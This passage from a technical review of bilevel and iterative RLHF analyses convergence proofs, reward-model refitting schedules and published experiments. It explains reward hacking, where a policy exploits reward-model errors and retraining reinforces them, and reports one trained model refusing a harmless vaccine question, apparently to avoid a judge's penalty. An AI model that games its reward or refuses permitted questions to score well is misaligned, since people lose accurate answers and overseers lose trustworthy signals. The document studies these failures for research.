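Li and colleagues prove that about ε⁻² samples are enough, without assuming a PL condition or a single best policy. They do assume that SAIL's loss is smooth, that the set of responses is finite and that the policy is log-linear, meaning that each response's logit is a weighted sum of fixed features. The worst-case objective doesn't need log-linear policies, so it can be used with a neural network. The convergence guarantee does need them, so it doesn't cover a language model, even if only the last layer is trained. The model applies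 a new softmax at every token, and the normalising constants don't cancel when two complete responses are compared.

The bound also uses a weaker measure of convergence than the earlier ones. The absolute value puts kinks in the objective, so the gradient need not shrink near a minimum. For example, the slope of |z| at z = 0.001 is still 1. Li and colleagues therefore bound the gradient of a smoothed version of the objective, the Moreau envelope. For |z| with a smoothing parameter of 1, this gradient is only 0.001 at the same point. A small envelope gradient means that a nearly stationary point of the original objective lies close by, but finding that point requires solving another optimisation problem.

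The test used prompts with 12 candidate responses each, a policy with seven parameters, and training labels biased by up to 0.075. Over ten random seeds, the robust version reduced the average worst-case loss from 0.6960 to 0.6932, but the loss under the ideal preferences rose from 0.6923 to 0.6931. Its implied reward gaps were about 0.5% as large as ordinary SAIL's.

A policy identical to the reference predicts 50% for every pair, so its loss is log 2, or 0.6931, whatever people prefer. On the worst-case measure, doing no training would therefore have matched or slightly beaten the robust method. Ordinary SAIL had also learned little, with a loss only 0.0008 below log 2. The experiment confirms that the added term reduces sensitivity to bias, but here it did so by removing nearly everything the policy had learned. Li and colleagues' score for choosing the radius also uses the ideal preferences,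 which are unknown in a real project.

### A small reward error and a bad policy

The best policy for the learned reward can be very bad even when all these assumptions hold and the reward model predicts people's choices almost perfectly on the reference policy's responses. This can happen, for example, if the rare response has a true reward of −3 instead of the learned 3 and the reward model is exactly right about everything else.

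The average absolute error under the reference policy is then 0.000006. Only two pairs in a million contain the rare response, so even a sample of 33,000 pairs for this one prompt would have a 94% chance of missing it. A test on such data would probably find nothing wrong. The next table shows what the best policy for the learned reward does.

| τ | exp(3/τ) | Best policy gives the rare response | True average reward |
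|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.002% | −0.00006 |
| 0.3 | 22,000 | 2.2% | −0.065 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 million | 77% | −2.3 |
| 0.1 | 10¹³ | over 99.9999% | −3.0 |

A policy that avoided the rare response would have an average true reward of 0, so the regret at τ = 0.1 (the loss compared with the best policy for the true reward) is as large as it can be. In general, suppose a response has reference probability p and the reward model overrates it enough that it leads all others by g. It becomes the policy's most likely output once τ falls below about g/log(1/p). For p = 10⁻⁶ and g = 3, the threshold is 0.22. Making the overrated response far rarer helps only a little, since p = 10⁻⁵⁰ lowers the threshold to 0.026.

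Low error guarantees low regret if τ is large enough. The best policy for a reward with range R multiplies a response's reference probability by at most exp(R/τ), so the average error under that policy is at most exp(R/τ) times the average error under the reference. Regret in the regularised objective is at most the sum of the average errors under the best policies for the learned and true rewards. With R = 3 for both rewards and τ = 1, this bound is about 40 times the measured error, or 0.00024 here. At τ = 0.1 the factor is about 2 × 10¹³, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

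If the reward model's error were at most 0.01 on every response, the regret would stay below 0.02 at every τ. But comparisons provide evidence only about the average error on the responses people see, and no realistic number of comparisons could cover 10⁵⁰ responses.

The outcome also depends on the inner solver, because a policy that never samples the rare response never learns to produce it. A weak solver would leave the policy near the reference and do no damage in this case. A solver as accurate as the convergence theorems require turns the small reward error into a large regret. Once the policy has moved to this bad response, on-policy comparisons may not expose the error either, since nearly every pair then contains that response twice.

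### What KL regularisation restores

The same factor, exp(R/τ), also supports a defence of the theory. Starting in every state helps gradient dominance only by ensuring that the current policy visits the states that the best policy would visit. For text, the KL penalty can do this instead. The probability of a prefix is the sum of the probabilities of its completions. The best policy raises each of these by a factor of at most exp(R/τ) over the reference policy, so it raises the probability of the prefix by at most the same factor, which is about 20 when R = 3 and τ = 1.

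For a policy at the reference, stored as a table of next-token probabilities, gradient dominance then holds with a factor of at least 1/20 for any number of prefixes, so the figure of 10⁵⁰ no longer applies. The factor weakens if training moves the policy away from prefixes that the best policy needs, and the result does not cover the shared parameters of a network. It does show that the 10⁷⁹ condition on λ comes from a worst case that a KL penalty can exclude.

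The assumptions are also sufficient conditions, so an algorithm may converge when they fail. Some of the design advice does not depend on them. For example, reward steps should be small when λ is large, whether the policy is a table or a network. Zeng and colleagues present the tabular softmax as a tool for the analysis and say that their algorithm works with any function approximation in practice. This is a reasonable use of the theory, provided that nobody takes its constants as settings for a real model.

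The KL penalty provides this protection but also limits how much training can improve the policy, because a response's probability can grow by at most a factor of exp(R/τ). At R = 3 and τ = 1, an excellent response that the reference gives once in 1,000 attempts can reach a probability of at most 2%. Lowering τ to 0.3 would let the policy give it 96% of the time if its reward were 3 and all other responses scored 0, but the bound on regret would then be about a thousand times weaker.

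## Testing the algorithms in experiments

An algorithm can still work when the assumptions of its proof fail. An experiment might show that it reaches a stationary point, that it beats alternation given the same data and computation, or that people prefer the model it produces. None of these results implies the others. For example, in the two-response problem, descent on the nested loss can converge and beat alternation on that loss, yet produce a worse policy.

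The table lists four experiments from 2023 and 2024. Shen and colleagues ran the first three, and Chakraborty and colleagues ran the fourth. None of them used labels supplied by people.

| Task | Source of rewards or labels | Baseline | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader–follower game with 100 states | Random reward tables | Each player follows its own gradient | 10 random games | Higher return for the leader |
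| Incentive design with 10 states | Random reward tables | Meta-gradient method; constant incentive | 5 random environments | Higher reward for the designer |
| Atari: Seaquest, BeamRider, MsPacman | The game's own reward | The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues; training on the true reward | Not reported | Level on Seaquest, ahead on the other two |
| Simulated robots: Walker, Door Open, Button Press | The task's true reward, with simulated human errors | PEBBLE, with and without SURF; training on the true reward | 5 seeds | Up to 63% fewer samples |

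### Games with known rewards

In the leader–follower game, both players see the state and each chooses one of five actions. The two choices determine both rewards and the next state. Shen and colleagues drew each reward between 0 and 1 and replaced values below 0.7 with zero. In the baseline, each player takes gradient steps on its own return and ignores how the other will respond. The comparison therefore directly tests the value of the term that accounts for this response, which alternating updates also omit in the toy problem.

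With either penalty, the leader earned more than with the baseline, and the value penalty did best. The follower's shortfall fell to zero. The step counts in the graphs include every step taken in the game, so the methods are compared at equal numbers of samples.

The result is good evidence that the penalty method can solve a nested problem, but weaker evidence that it works for RLHF. The upper-level objective in this game is the leader's return, so improving it gives the leader what it wants by definition. In RLHF the upper-level objective is a prediction loss, and reducing it does not guarantee a policy that people want.

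The random games are also easy in that the players' actions have little effect on which state comes next. Shen and colleagues drew every transition weight between 0 and 1 and then normalised the weights, so each action leads to each of the 100 states with a probability of around 1%. If the weights were drawn uniformly, two actions typically differ in the expected value of the next state by only about 8% of the spread in value between states. The players therefore face something close to a series of one-step decisions, with few of the rare states and long-delayed rewards that make the constants in the theorems so large.

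The penalty weight, λ = 2, was far below the value the theory requires. At this weight, the lemma for the value penalty guarantees only that the follower's shortfall is no larger than the leader's largest possible return. The observed shortfall was close to zero, so the worst-case condition on λ was much stricter than necessary here.

In the incentive-design task, two players compete in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A designer adds up to 0.2 to the reward for each combination of state and actions to try to steer the players towards an equilibrium that serves the designer's goal. The penalty is the total amount the players could gain if each changed strategy while the other kept theirs. In matching pennies with stakes of 1, if one player shows heads 60% of the time and the other 50%, the second player could gain 0.2 on average by always playing the best response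 to heads. The first could gain nothing, so the penalty is 0.2.

Both PBRL and the meta-gradient baseline reached an approximate equilibrium, and PBRL's equilibrium gave the designer a higher reward. Shen and colleagues also ran the unmodified game, with a constant incentive, and both methods improved on it. But the baseline may have been weak, because a meta-gradient method differentiates through the players' learning steps and this one used only a single step. In the toy problem, one inner step of size 0.1 moves y by 0.4 for each unit of x, whereas the full response is 2, so differentiating through that step would capture a fifth of the effect.

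### A fixed or a vanishing entropy bonus

Zeng and colleagues tested their single-loop algorithm in 2026 on a problem involving the position of a goal in a GridWorld, a small board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. They report that it converged to a substantially better solution than comparable baselines. They also ran a version with a fixed entropy weight and found that solving the regularised problem generally gives a suboptimal solution to the original one.

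A small calculation, separate from their experiment, shows how this can happen. Suppose a leader offers an incentive x for one of two otherwise equal actions, at a cost of 0.1 per unit, and receives 1 whenever the follower takes that action. If the follower has no entropy bonus, any positive incentive is enough, so the leader can earn almost 1. With an entropy bonus of weight τ = 1, the follower takes the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and the leader's best incentive is 2.06. Offering 2.06 to a follower without the bonus earns the leader 0.79. At τ = 0.1 the best incentive falls to 0.46, which earns the leader 0.95 from a follower without the bonus.

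The finding does not count against a fixed KL penalty in RLHF, where the penalty is part of the goal.

### What a convergence test would measure

The theorems bound a squared gradient, but Shen and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues plot returns. We can't tell from these curves whether a return levels off because the algorithm has reached a stationary point, because noise cancels its progress, or because the steps have become too small.

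In the leader–follower game, a program could compute the exact gradient at each round and compare it with the noisy estimate that the algorithm used. This direct check would take little compute, because the two policies have only 1,000 parameters in total (100 × 5 each) and the experimenter knows every transition probability. On a small GridWorld, the program could also solve the inner problem exactly for every possible goal position, which would show whether a stationary point was the best one.

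Matching the predicted rate is harder because the bounds are upper limits, so a run that improves faster is also consistent with them. Only a persistently slower run would indicate a problem, either a failed assumption or a mistake in the implementation or proof.

### Atari games with computed labels

For Atari, Shen and colleagues followed the set-up of Christiano and colleagues but replaced the human raters with a rule that selects whichever of two 25-step clips has the higher game reward. The reward model trained for 500 passes over 576 labelled pairs before the policy started to learn from it. A third system trained on the true reward to estimate the best achievable performance.

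On Seaquest, PBRL and the 2017 method reached similar final scores, but the 2017 method was less stable. On BeamRider and MsPacman, PBRL scored higher than the 2017 method and came close to the system trained on the true reward.

Without the number of runs, it's hard to say how much of this is luck. If two equally good methods each get one run per game, a given method will lead on at least two of the three games half the time. Shen and colleagues also point to PBRL's higher best-episode return, but this is a poor measure because erratic performance raises it. The highest of 100 normally distributed scores is, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so if two methods have the same mean, the noisier one will usually have the higher best score.

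It is also unclear how much of the bilevel method the Atari runs used. The penalty affects the reward update only if the algorithm keeps two policies, but Shen and colleagues describe only one policy network for these runs. If there was only one, the runs would differ from the 2017 method only by including the upper-level loss in the policy's update.

The computed labels make the measurement of success more reliable. Because the game supplies a true reward, a policy that exploited errors in the reward model would get a high learned reward but a low true one. But the labels are also unusually clean, since one fixed scale determines every choice and no two raters disagree. The experiment therefore can't test the main worry about the nested loss, which is that it steers the policy away from outputs on which people disagree.

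### Robots and simulated teachers

Chakraborty and colleagues compared A-PARL with PEBBLE and PEBBLE+SURF on three tasks. PEBBLE, a 2021 method, alternates between fitting the reward and training the policy, and PEBBLE+SURF adds unlabelled data and data augmentation. In the Walker task, a two-legged robot has to move forward without falling. In the other two, a robot arm opens a door or presses a button.

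Simulated teachers labelled pairs of clips using the true reward, with several kinds of human error built in. One version follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a constant that sets how rational the teacher is. When one clip's reward is 3 points higher, lowering the constant from 1 to 0.5 cuts the teacher's accuracy from 95.3% to 81.8%. Another setting makes the teacher short-sighted by giving the end of a clip more weight than its start. With a discount of 0.9 per step, an event 20 steps before the end has 12% of its normal weight.

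A-PARL came close to the performance of the system trained on the true reward, and did so sooner than either baseline. At best, it needed 63% fewer samples, or 370,000 where a baseline would need a million. These samples appear to be simulator steps, which are easier to collect than human labels, so the figure doesn't show how many human comparisons the method would save.

The comparison with PEBBLE is the nearest thing in these experiments to switching off the bilevel term in preference learning, because all the methods used the same learning rates and optimiser. It still has two weaknesses:

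- The runs used first-order approximations, whereas the theorem assumes exact gradients and second derivatives. The results therefore support a practical variant of A-PARL and can't confirm the convergence rate.
- Chakraborty and colleagues limited the amount of augmentation in PEBBLE+SURF to make the comparison fair. They acknowledge that more or better augmentation could improve that baseline significantly.

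They also attribute the gap between PEBBLE and the system trained on the true reward to a misaligned objective. Some of that gap would exist with any objective, because PEBBLE has to infer the reward from a limited number of comparisons, while the other system receives the correct reward at every step.

To check whether the policy had learned to exploit the reward model, Chakraborty and colleagues looked at its behaviour after 500,000 steps on the door task. The A-PARL robot opened the door, while the PEBBLE robot got stuck. This is a useful check that the high return reflects the intended behaviour. But the pictures don't show that PEBBLE was exploiting its reward, because a robot that gets stuck halfway through training may just have learned less.

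The simulated errors make this test closer to RLHF than the Atari one. But every teacher starts from the same true reward, so the errors obscure a single shared preference. The test does not include raters who want different things, such as 60% wanting one response and 40% wanting the other.

### Small and medium-sized language models

In a more recent test than the others, Zeng and colleagues also applied their penalty-based algorithm to RLHF. They fine-tuned a small language model to write happy tweets and again report a better solution than the baselines found. However, they set the weight τ to zero. One of their theorems requires a fixed, positive τ and the other requires a τ that decays gradually, so neither covers this run. A success here is evidence that the algorithm is useful outside the conditions its theorems cover.

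The task is also relatively easy, because happiness is a single quality that a program can estimate from a short text, while people who compare answers to a question weigh accuracy, tone, length and safety. A method could do well on tweets and still fail when these qualities conflict. With no entropy bonus to keep its outputs varied, a model could also score well by repeating one cheerful sentence, so tests like this should report diversity as well as the score.

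In 2024, Ding and colleagues tested three designs of SAIL on larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Each design uses a different mixture of data, defined by where the prompts, responses and preference labels come from. They report that SAIL significantly outperformed all existing baselines with little extra computation, whether or not an outside source labelled the new response pairs.

Comparing these designs with DPO can't isolate the effect of the bilevel term, because DPO learns from a fixed dataset and SAIL can differ from it in the responses, the labels and the gradient at once. New responses could explain an improvement even if the added gradient did nothing. The informative baseline is SAIL with the coefficient on the added gradient set to zero and everything else unchanged.

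In the experiment without an outside labeller, the policy's own labels add no information about people's preferences, so any improvement must come from making better use of the original comparisons, for example by applying what the model learned from them to similar responses. This may well be worthwhile, but it doesn't correct errors in the original comparisons.

The claim about computation also depends on the baseline. Training on stored pairs only requires the model to score existing text, which it can do in one pass, while generating a new response takes a pass for every token. Computing the added gradient may take little time once the responses exist, but a comparison with DPO should include the time spent generating them.

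### What has followed since 2024

Much of the later work has improved the proofs. Two 2026 papers, one by Saxena and colleagues and the other by Saxena and Aggarwal, list an algorithm or formulation and a sample bound as their contributions, but no experimental results. The methods with better exponents therefore rank higher on worst-case bounds, but we don't yet know whether the closed-form hypergradient beats a penalty method on a real task.

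The constrained method particularly needs a test of the noise in its gradient estimate. The bound accounts for this noise, but only an experiment can show whether the estimate is usable with a realistic number of runs.

Other recent experiments address related problems. Li and colleagues tested robustness to biased labels with a seven-parameter policy, Wolf and colleagues studied repeated refitting, and Gauthier and colleagues examined how a policy can influence the next reward model. None of these experiments directly tested the extra term in RLHF on a language model of useful size.

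### The design of a fair comparison

Testing the effect of the bilevel term requires two training runs that differ only in that term. Both would start from the same supervised model and reward model, use the same KL weight, and send new pairs from their current policy to the same raters at the same intervals. One run would treat the pairs as fixed while fitting the reward. The other would add the bilevel term at a chosen strength.

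A shuffled version of the indirect term makes a good control. For one-response training, this term is a covariance between losses and score gradients, so shuffling the losses among several pairs for the same prompt makes it zero on average but leaves the estimate noisy. If the shuffled run improves as much as the real one, the benefit comes from the noise. Another control could add an ordinary exploration bonus, tuned to produce equally varied pairs, to test whether variety alone explains the gain.

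Methods that use the same number of labels can need different amounts of computation. Suppose each method collects 100 labels in each of 100 rounds, and a bilevel round takes twice as long because two policies generate text. Both methods use 10,000 labels, but the ordinary one finishes in half the time. The experiment should let it spend the remaining time on further policy updates or a larger reward model. A second comparison at equal numbers of updates would show what the bilevel term does before accounting for its extra computing time.

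Tuning one method more than another can make it look better even when the two are equally good. Suppose win rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across random seeds. If an experimenter tries 20 equally good settings of one method once each, the best result will on average be about 5.6 points above the method's true win rate by chance. Both methods should get the same number of tuning trials, and the final comparison should use new seeds.

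With the same variation, an experiment with five seeds per method can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 36 seeds per method (with a 5% significance level and 80% power). Pairing the runs helps if both methods start from the same checkpoint and see the same prompts in the same order. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.8, about ten pairs are enough to detect a 2-point difference.

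Quality must be measured with something outside the training loop. The upper-level loss is unsuitable because the policy can lower it by producing easier pairs, and so is the learned reward, because the policy was trained to maximise it. A separate reward model would be an inexpensive first check, though it may share the first one's errors. The main measure should be blind comparisons by people who supplied no training labels, on prompts that neither method has used. If one model's true win rate is 53%, about 2,200 judgements are needed to distinguish it from an even split. These should be spread over the models from all the seeds, because judgements of a single pair of models cannot show whether training again would give the same result.

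The experimenter should also measure the reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of human-labelled pairs. The policy can't make these pairs easier to predict, so the test would reveal a reward model that predicts its own policy's pairs well but other pairs badly.

Finally, the experiments should vary both the strength of the term and the number of labels. If the term helps mainly by exploring, its advantage should be largest when labels are scarce and shrink as more are collected. If steering dominates, a stronger term should make the answers worse even when labels are plentiful, as it does in the two-response problem.

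## Retraining the reward model on the policy's own output

Standard RLHF fits the reward model and trains the policy in turn, once or repeatedly, instead of solving the nested problem. The timing of each refit matters because the policy's output becomes less like the text the reward model was trained on.

### Three schedules

The simplest schedule fits the reward model once, to comparisons of the supervised model's responses, and keeps it fixed throughout policy training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats this as the standard procedure for language models.

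Under the second schedule, developers refit the reward model between rounds, on comparisons of the latest policy's responses. Gauthier and colleagues call this iterative RLHF and say that leading pipelines have moved towards it. They cite papers from 2022 and 2023 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which are too old to establish how developers train current models or whether any of them now uses a bilevel solver. In the pipelines that Gauthier and colleagues describe, developers simply alternate between fitting the reward model and fitting the policy.

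The third schedule updates the reward model while the policy is training. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 with a steady supply of human labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) does it without new labels by adapting a reward model trained on older pairs to the current policy's responses. In its tests, this sped up PPO training and improved the true reward on a separate evaluation set.

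Training tasks whose answers a program can check, such as many mathematics problems, need none of these schedules because there is no learned reward model to refit.

### How scores rise while quality falls

Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but the quality that people see stalls or falls. Simply selecting the highest-scoring answers can start it. Suppose a policy offers eight equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will on average score 1.42 points above the mean, even though it is no better than the others. Training the policy on answers selected this way makes it produce more answers that the reward model overrates.

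Ackermann and colleagues explain the problem as a shift in the data. A reward model fitted to the supervised model's responses is the best available one for those responses, but different parameters may be better for the responses the policy gives later. Even unlimited labels on the supervised model's responses would not fix this. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly, because otherwise the true reward would be the best fit for any mix of responses.

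Refitting on new responses helps, but it can also settle on a bad answer. A small calculation, not taken from these papers, shows this. A prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with lengths 0, 1 and 2 and true utilities 0, 2 and 1. The reward model can only give w points per unit of length, so it cannot represent these utilities. People always compare the policy's answer with the short one, and there is no KL penalty.

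If the policy produces the medium answer, fitting the comparisons gives w = 2. The medium answer then gets its correct score of 2, but the long one scores 4, so the policy switches to long answers. Fitting new comparisons lowers w to 0.5, which gives the long answer its correct score of 1 but the medium answer only 0.5. The policy therefore stays with the long answer, and further retraining changes nothing. The reward model scores everything the policy produces correctly, but people get an answer worth 1 when they could have had one worth 2.

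Keeping the old comparisons would not be enough. With equal numbers of medium and long answers in the data, w is 0.79, and the long answer scores higher whenever w is positive. A reward model with a separate score for each answer would solve the problem if it were also trained on the old data.

### Putting the policy first

In the nested problem discussed so far, the reward model is the leader. Gauthier and colleagues credit the reverse order to STA-RLHF (Makar-Limanov and colleagues, 2024), which makes the policy the leader and solves the problem with heuristic nested gradients. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also makes the policy the leader, but its follower is the worst preference distribution within a fixed distance of the observed one. This protects against errors in the labels, including labels that the model produces itself.

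With x for the reward parameters and y for the policy parameters, the policy-first problem is

maximise J(y, x⋆(y)) over y, where x⋆(y) minimises L(y, x).

J is the average learned reward minus the KL penalty, and L is the reward model's prediction loss on data from policy y, plus a regularising term. The chain rule splits the gradient into two parts:

dJ/dy = ∂J/∂y + (∂J/∂x)(dx⋆/dy).

The term ∂J/∂y is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, which Gauthier and colleagues call parameter steering, measures how a change in the policy will change its scores after the reward model's next refit. Dropping this term can lead to what they call "alignment collapse", in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces those errors.

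This failure occurs in the three-answer example. Let q be the probability of the long answer, so the average score is J = (1 + q)w. At q = 1 and w = 0.5, raising q increases J at a rate of 0.5 if w stays fixed. But raising q also lowers the refitted w at a rate of 0.33, which contributes −0.66 to the gradient of J. The full gradient is therefore −0.16, and following it leads back to the medium answer.

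### What the steering term rewards

For a whole language model, dx⋆/dy is a matrix with one entry for every pair of policy and reward parameters. Gauthier and colleagues avoid forming it by using influence functions, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model shifts when one data point gets slightly more weight. The influence of response a is

I(a) = −L_xx⁻¹ ∇_x ℓ(a),

where ℓ(a) is the prediction loss on that response, averaged over the responses people compare it with, and L_xx is the matrix of second derivatives of L. The full gradient then has the form of an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

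r_x(a) + ⟨g, I(a)⟩,

where g is the average of ∇_x r_x over the policy's responses. The added term is a bonus for responses that would raise the policy's average score after the refit, and a charge for those that would lower it.

This ordering avoids the distortion found earlier in the two-response problem. Comparisons with a uniform reference policy recover the true gap whatever policy is being trained, so the steering term is zero.

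Gauthier and colleagues argue more generally that a policy trained on the full gradient corrects itself, because it discounts responses that the reward model currently scores too highly. A good argument supports this when labellers give utility scores and the reward model fits them by least squares. If the model can add a constant to every score, its average prediction on the training data equals the average utility of that data, apart from the effect of regularisation. Maximising the refitted score is then the same as maximising true utility.

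Comparisons do not guarantee this equality. If the utilities in the three-answer example are changed to 4 for the medium answer and 4.5 for the long one, ordinary retraining settles on the long answer with w = 2.25, which is the best outcome. The full gradient moves the policy away from it, because medium answers win their comparisons so often that including some of them raises w, which raises the score of the long answers. The learned score is highest, at about 4.9, when 41% of the answers are medium, but the true average utility is then only 4.3.

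| Method | True utility when medium = 2, long = 1 | True utility when medium = 4, long = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| Full gradient | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| First-order correction with true preferences, weight 10 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

In the second case, the policy has learned to keep its future reward model's scores too high. The full gradient is the correct gradient of J, but J is still a learned score.

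### The cheap version

The bottom row of the table uses the correction that Gauthier and colleagues propose, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO). The exact steering term needs the inverse of L_xx, which is too large to compute for a language model. FPO replaces that inverse with the identity matrix, replaces the average gradient g with the gradient for the response itself, and uses the current reward parameters instead of fully refitted ones. For a response a compared with b, the correction is

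−[P_x(a preferred to b) − P(a preferred to b)] · ⟨∇_x r_x(a), ∇_x r_x(a) − ∇_x r_x(b)⟩,

where P_x is the reward model's prediction and P is the true preference. A weight κ multiplies the correction before training adds it to the reward. (Gauthier and colleagues write γ for this weight.)

In the first case of the example, at w = 0.5, the reward model predicts that people prefer the medium answer to the short one 62.2% of the time, but the true figure is 88.1%, so the correction is +0.258. At κ = 10, this raises the medium answer's total from 0.5 to 3.08, above the long answer's 1, and the policy switches to the medium answer. After the refit, w is 2 and the long answer scores 4. The reward model now overrates the long answer, and the correction lowers its total to about −6, so the policy stays with the medium answer.

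This version behaves differently from the exact term in the second case because it measures only the reward model's error on each answer. The exact term also includes the inverse curvature of the loss, which is about 23 there, so a few medium answers strongly influence w. Setting the curvature to 1 removes most of that influence. In this example the approximation is better for people than the exact term, though a large enough κ would spoil the result again.

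Outside a simulation, the true preference P is unknown for a new response. The lookahead version of Gauthier and colleagues' method therefore estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update narrowed the score gap between a and b, the previous gap was probably too large, so the method penalises the policy for producing a. Suppose the gap falls from 1.20 to 1.10 and the squared length of its gradient is 4. The estimated error is 0.10/4 = 0.025, in units that depend on the reward model's learning rate.

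Once w has settled at 0.5, where the example gets stuck, consecutive reward models are identical. The lookahead version then estimates zero error for every answer, including the medium one that the reward model scores too low. It can therefore influence the policy only while the reward model is still changing, whereas the version with true preferences can also lead the policy out of a collapsed state.

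### Two simulations

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea with a linear reward model. The policy chose a point in 50 dimensions, only three of which affected true utility. Under standard training, the policy increasingly used the other 47 dimensions and true utility fell, while FPO came close to the best point.

They also analysed an idealised form of this setting, in which the policy makes its best response in every round. That response points in the same direction as the reward weights, and the reward update changes the weights only along that direction. Training can therefore change the length of the weight vector but not its direction. With their settings, the best point along a typical starting direction has a utility of about 6 out of 10. The policy in this model tries only one action per round, so the lack of exploration contributes as much to this result as the missing steering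 term does.

The other simulation used ten dimensions and a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units as the reward model. True utility had a single peak. Training ran for 4,000 rounds, each with 15 policy steps and five new samples, and the reward model learned from the latest 50 samples. Standard training moved towards the peak and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Results were similar across five random seeds. The correction used the true utility, so this simulation does not test the lookahead version.

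Two ordinary changes also helped standard training in the same simulation. Enlarging both hidden layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all the training data, up to 20,000 samples, let standard training approach the peak even with the small network. A buffer of the last 500 samples (100 rounds) did not help consistently. A developer who sees signs of collapse can try a larger reward model and a complete record of past comparisons more easily than a new gradient term.

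One assumption of the theory also fails in the simulation. The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, so that each policy leads to a single best reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked the curvature at 81 points during training and found a direction of negative curvature every time. They also compared the policy gradients produced by the first-order correction with those produced by the correction that uses the inverse matrix, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This suggests that the first-order correction is a good approximation of the inverse formula. But where the curvature is negative, the inverse formula no longer describes how a best-fitting reward model would change with the policy, so the agreement does not justify either correction without strong convexity.

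### The test on a language model

For a more realistic test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight answers of up to 32 tokens to one prompt. Standard training picked the answer with the highest learned reward, while FPO picked the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen answer, and the reward model learned from a comparison between that answer and a reference. Only the reward model's last layer changed, so the gradients were small enough to compute on a laptop.

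A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained policies on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | Wins for the second | Ties | First's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with true preferences against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
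| FPO with true preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The top row is the strongest result, but FPO with true preferences had more information than standard training. It used the preference source's judgements of all eight candidates before choosing one, while standard training used judgements only of the answer it had already chosen. With human labellers, this version of FPO would need roughly eight times as many judgements. A fair baseline would use the extra judgements too, for instance by training the reward model on all eight answers.

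The lookahead version works without such help, so its result matters more for practice. Its p-value is 0.029 in a one-sided test for improvement and 0.057 in a two-sided test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Both p-values account only for variation between questions, because Gauthier and colleagues trained each language model with a single seed.

The "true preferences" in this experiment also have an unusual source, a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that scores a response by how much probability it assigns to each token. If one response has an average loss of 1.0 per token and another has 1.5, the simulated rater prefers the first 62% of the time. The training target is therefore text that is likely under a small model, while the final judge scores truthfulness. A better truthfulness score does not necessarily mean that FPO followed the simulated preferences more closely.

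The published examples suggest another reason for the gain. The judge is instructed to penalise confident false statements, and the model trained using FPO with true preferences sometimes avoids them by declining to answer. When asked which common vaccines permanently modify DNA, it replied that it couldn't provide information, whereas the models trained with the standard method and the lookahead version correctly said that none do. In other cases it rejected a false premise that the standard model accepted. Scoring refusals separately from correct answers would show how much each contributes to the gain.

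Gauthier and colleagues checked for two possible problems. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was about 49% for all three models, so the gain came with no visible loss there. In the lookahead run, the estimated error had the same sign as the real one for 93% of candidates. That supports the estimate while the reward model is still learning, when it should work best. However, the comparisons do not include the starting model, so we can't tell whether standard training had collapsed or merely improved less.

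### Reusing old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues propose a remedy, off-policy corrected reward modelling, that needs no new labels and does not change the policy gradient. It refits the reward model on the original pairs but gives more weight to those the current policy is likely to produce. The weight is the correction factor for older pairs described earlier, which is the pair's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the supervised model that produced it. With enough data, minimising the weighted loss gives the same reward model as training on new comparisons from the current policy would.

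If the current policy makes every token of two 50-token responses 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 13,800, and a few such pairs can dominate the fit. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest weight. Reweighting also can't supply information about responses missing from the data, such as the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example of small reward errors and large regret.

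They repeat the procedure in stages, usually training the policy on 100,000 samples between refits. Each stage also makes the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, since the new reward model should be most accurate there. Refitting more often gave worse results, possibly because the value estimates that PPO relies on start over after each refit.

The tests used a large reward model as a stand-in for people. In a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, three stages raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6%, averaged over three seeds. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and one seed, the rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and final judgements, it rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about three or four percentage points.

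An ablation on the smaller summarisation model separates the parts of the method, with one seed for each row.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference accounts for 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gap between PPO and the full method. The corrected reward model accounts for at most the remaining 4.2, which is not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 2.9 points for the full method).

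The weights were also almost equal in these runs, because Ackermann and colleagues raised each one to the power 0.001 to reduce noise. This turns a weight of 13,800 into 1.01. To halve a pair's weight, the current policy would have to make the pair 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less likely, which for two 50-token responses is a factor of about a thousand per token. The proof for exact weights therefore explains little about the language-model results. It is more relevant to their two-dimensional demonstration, where they used the weights unchanged and came close to the best policy in three rounds.

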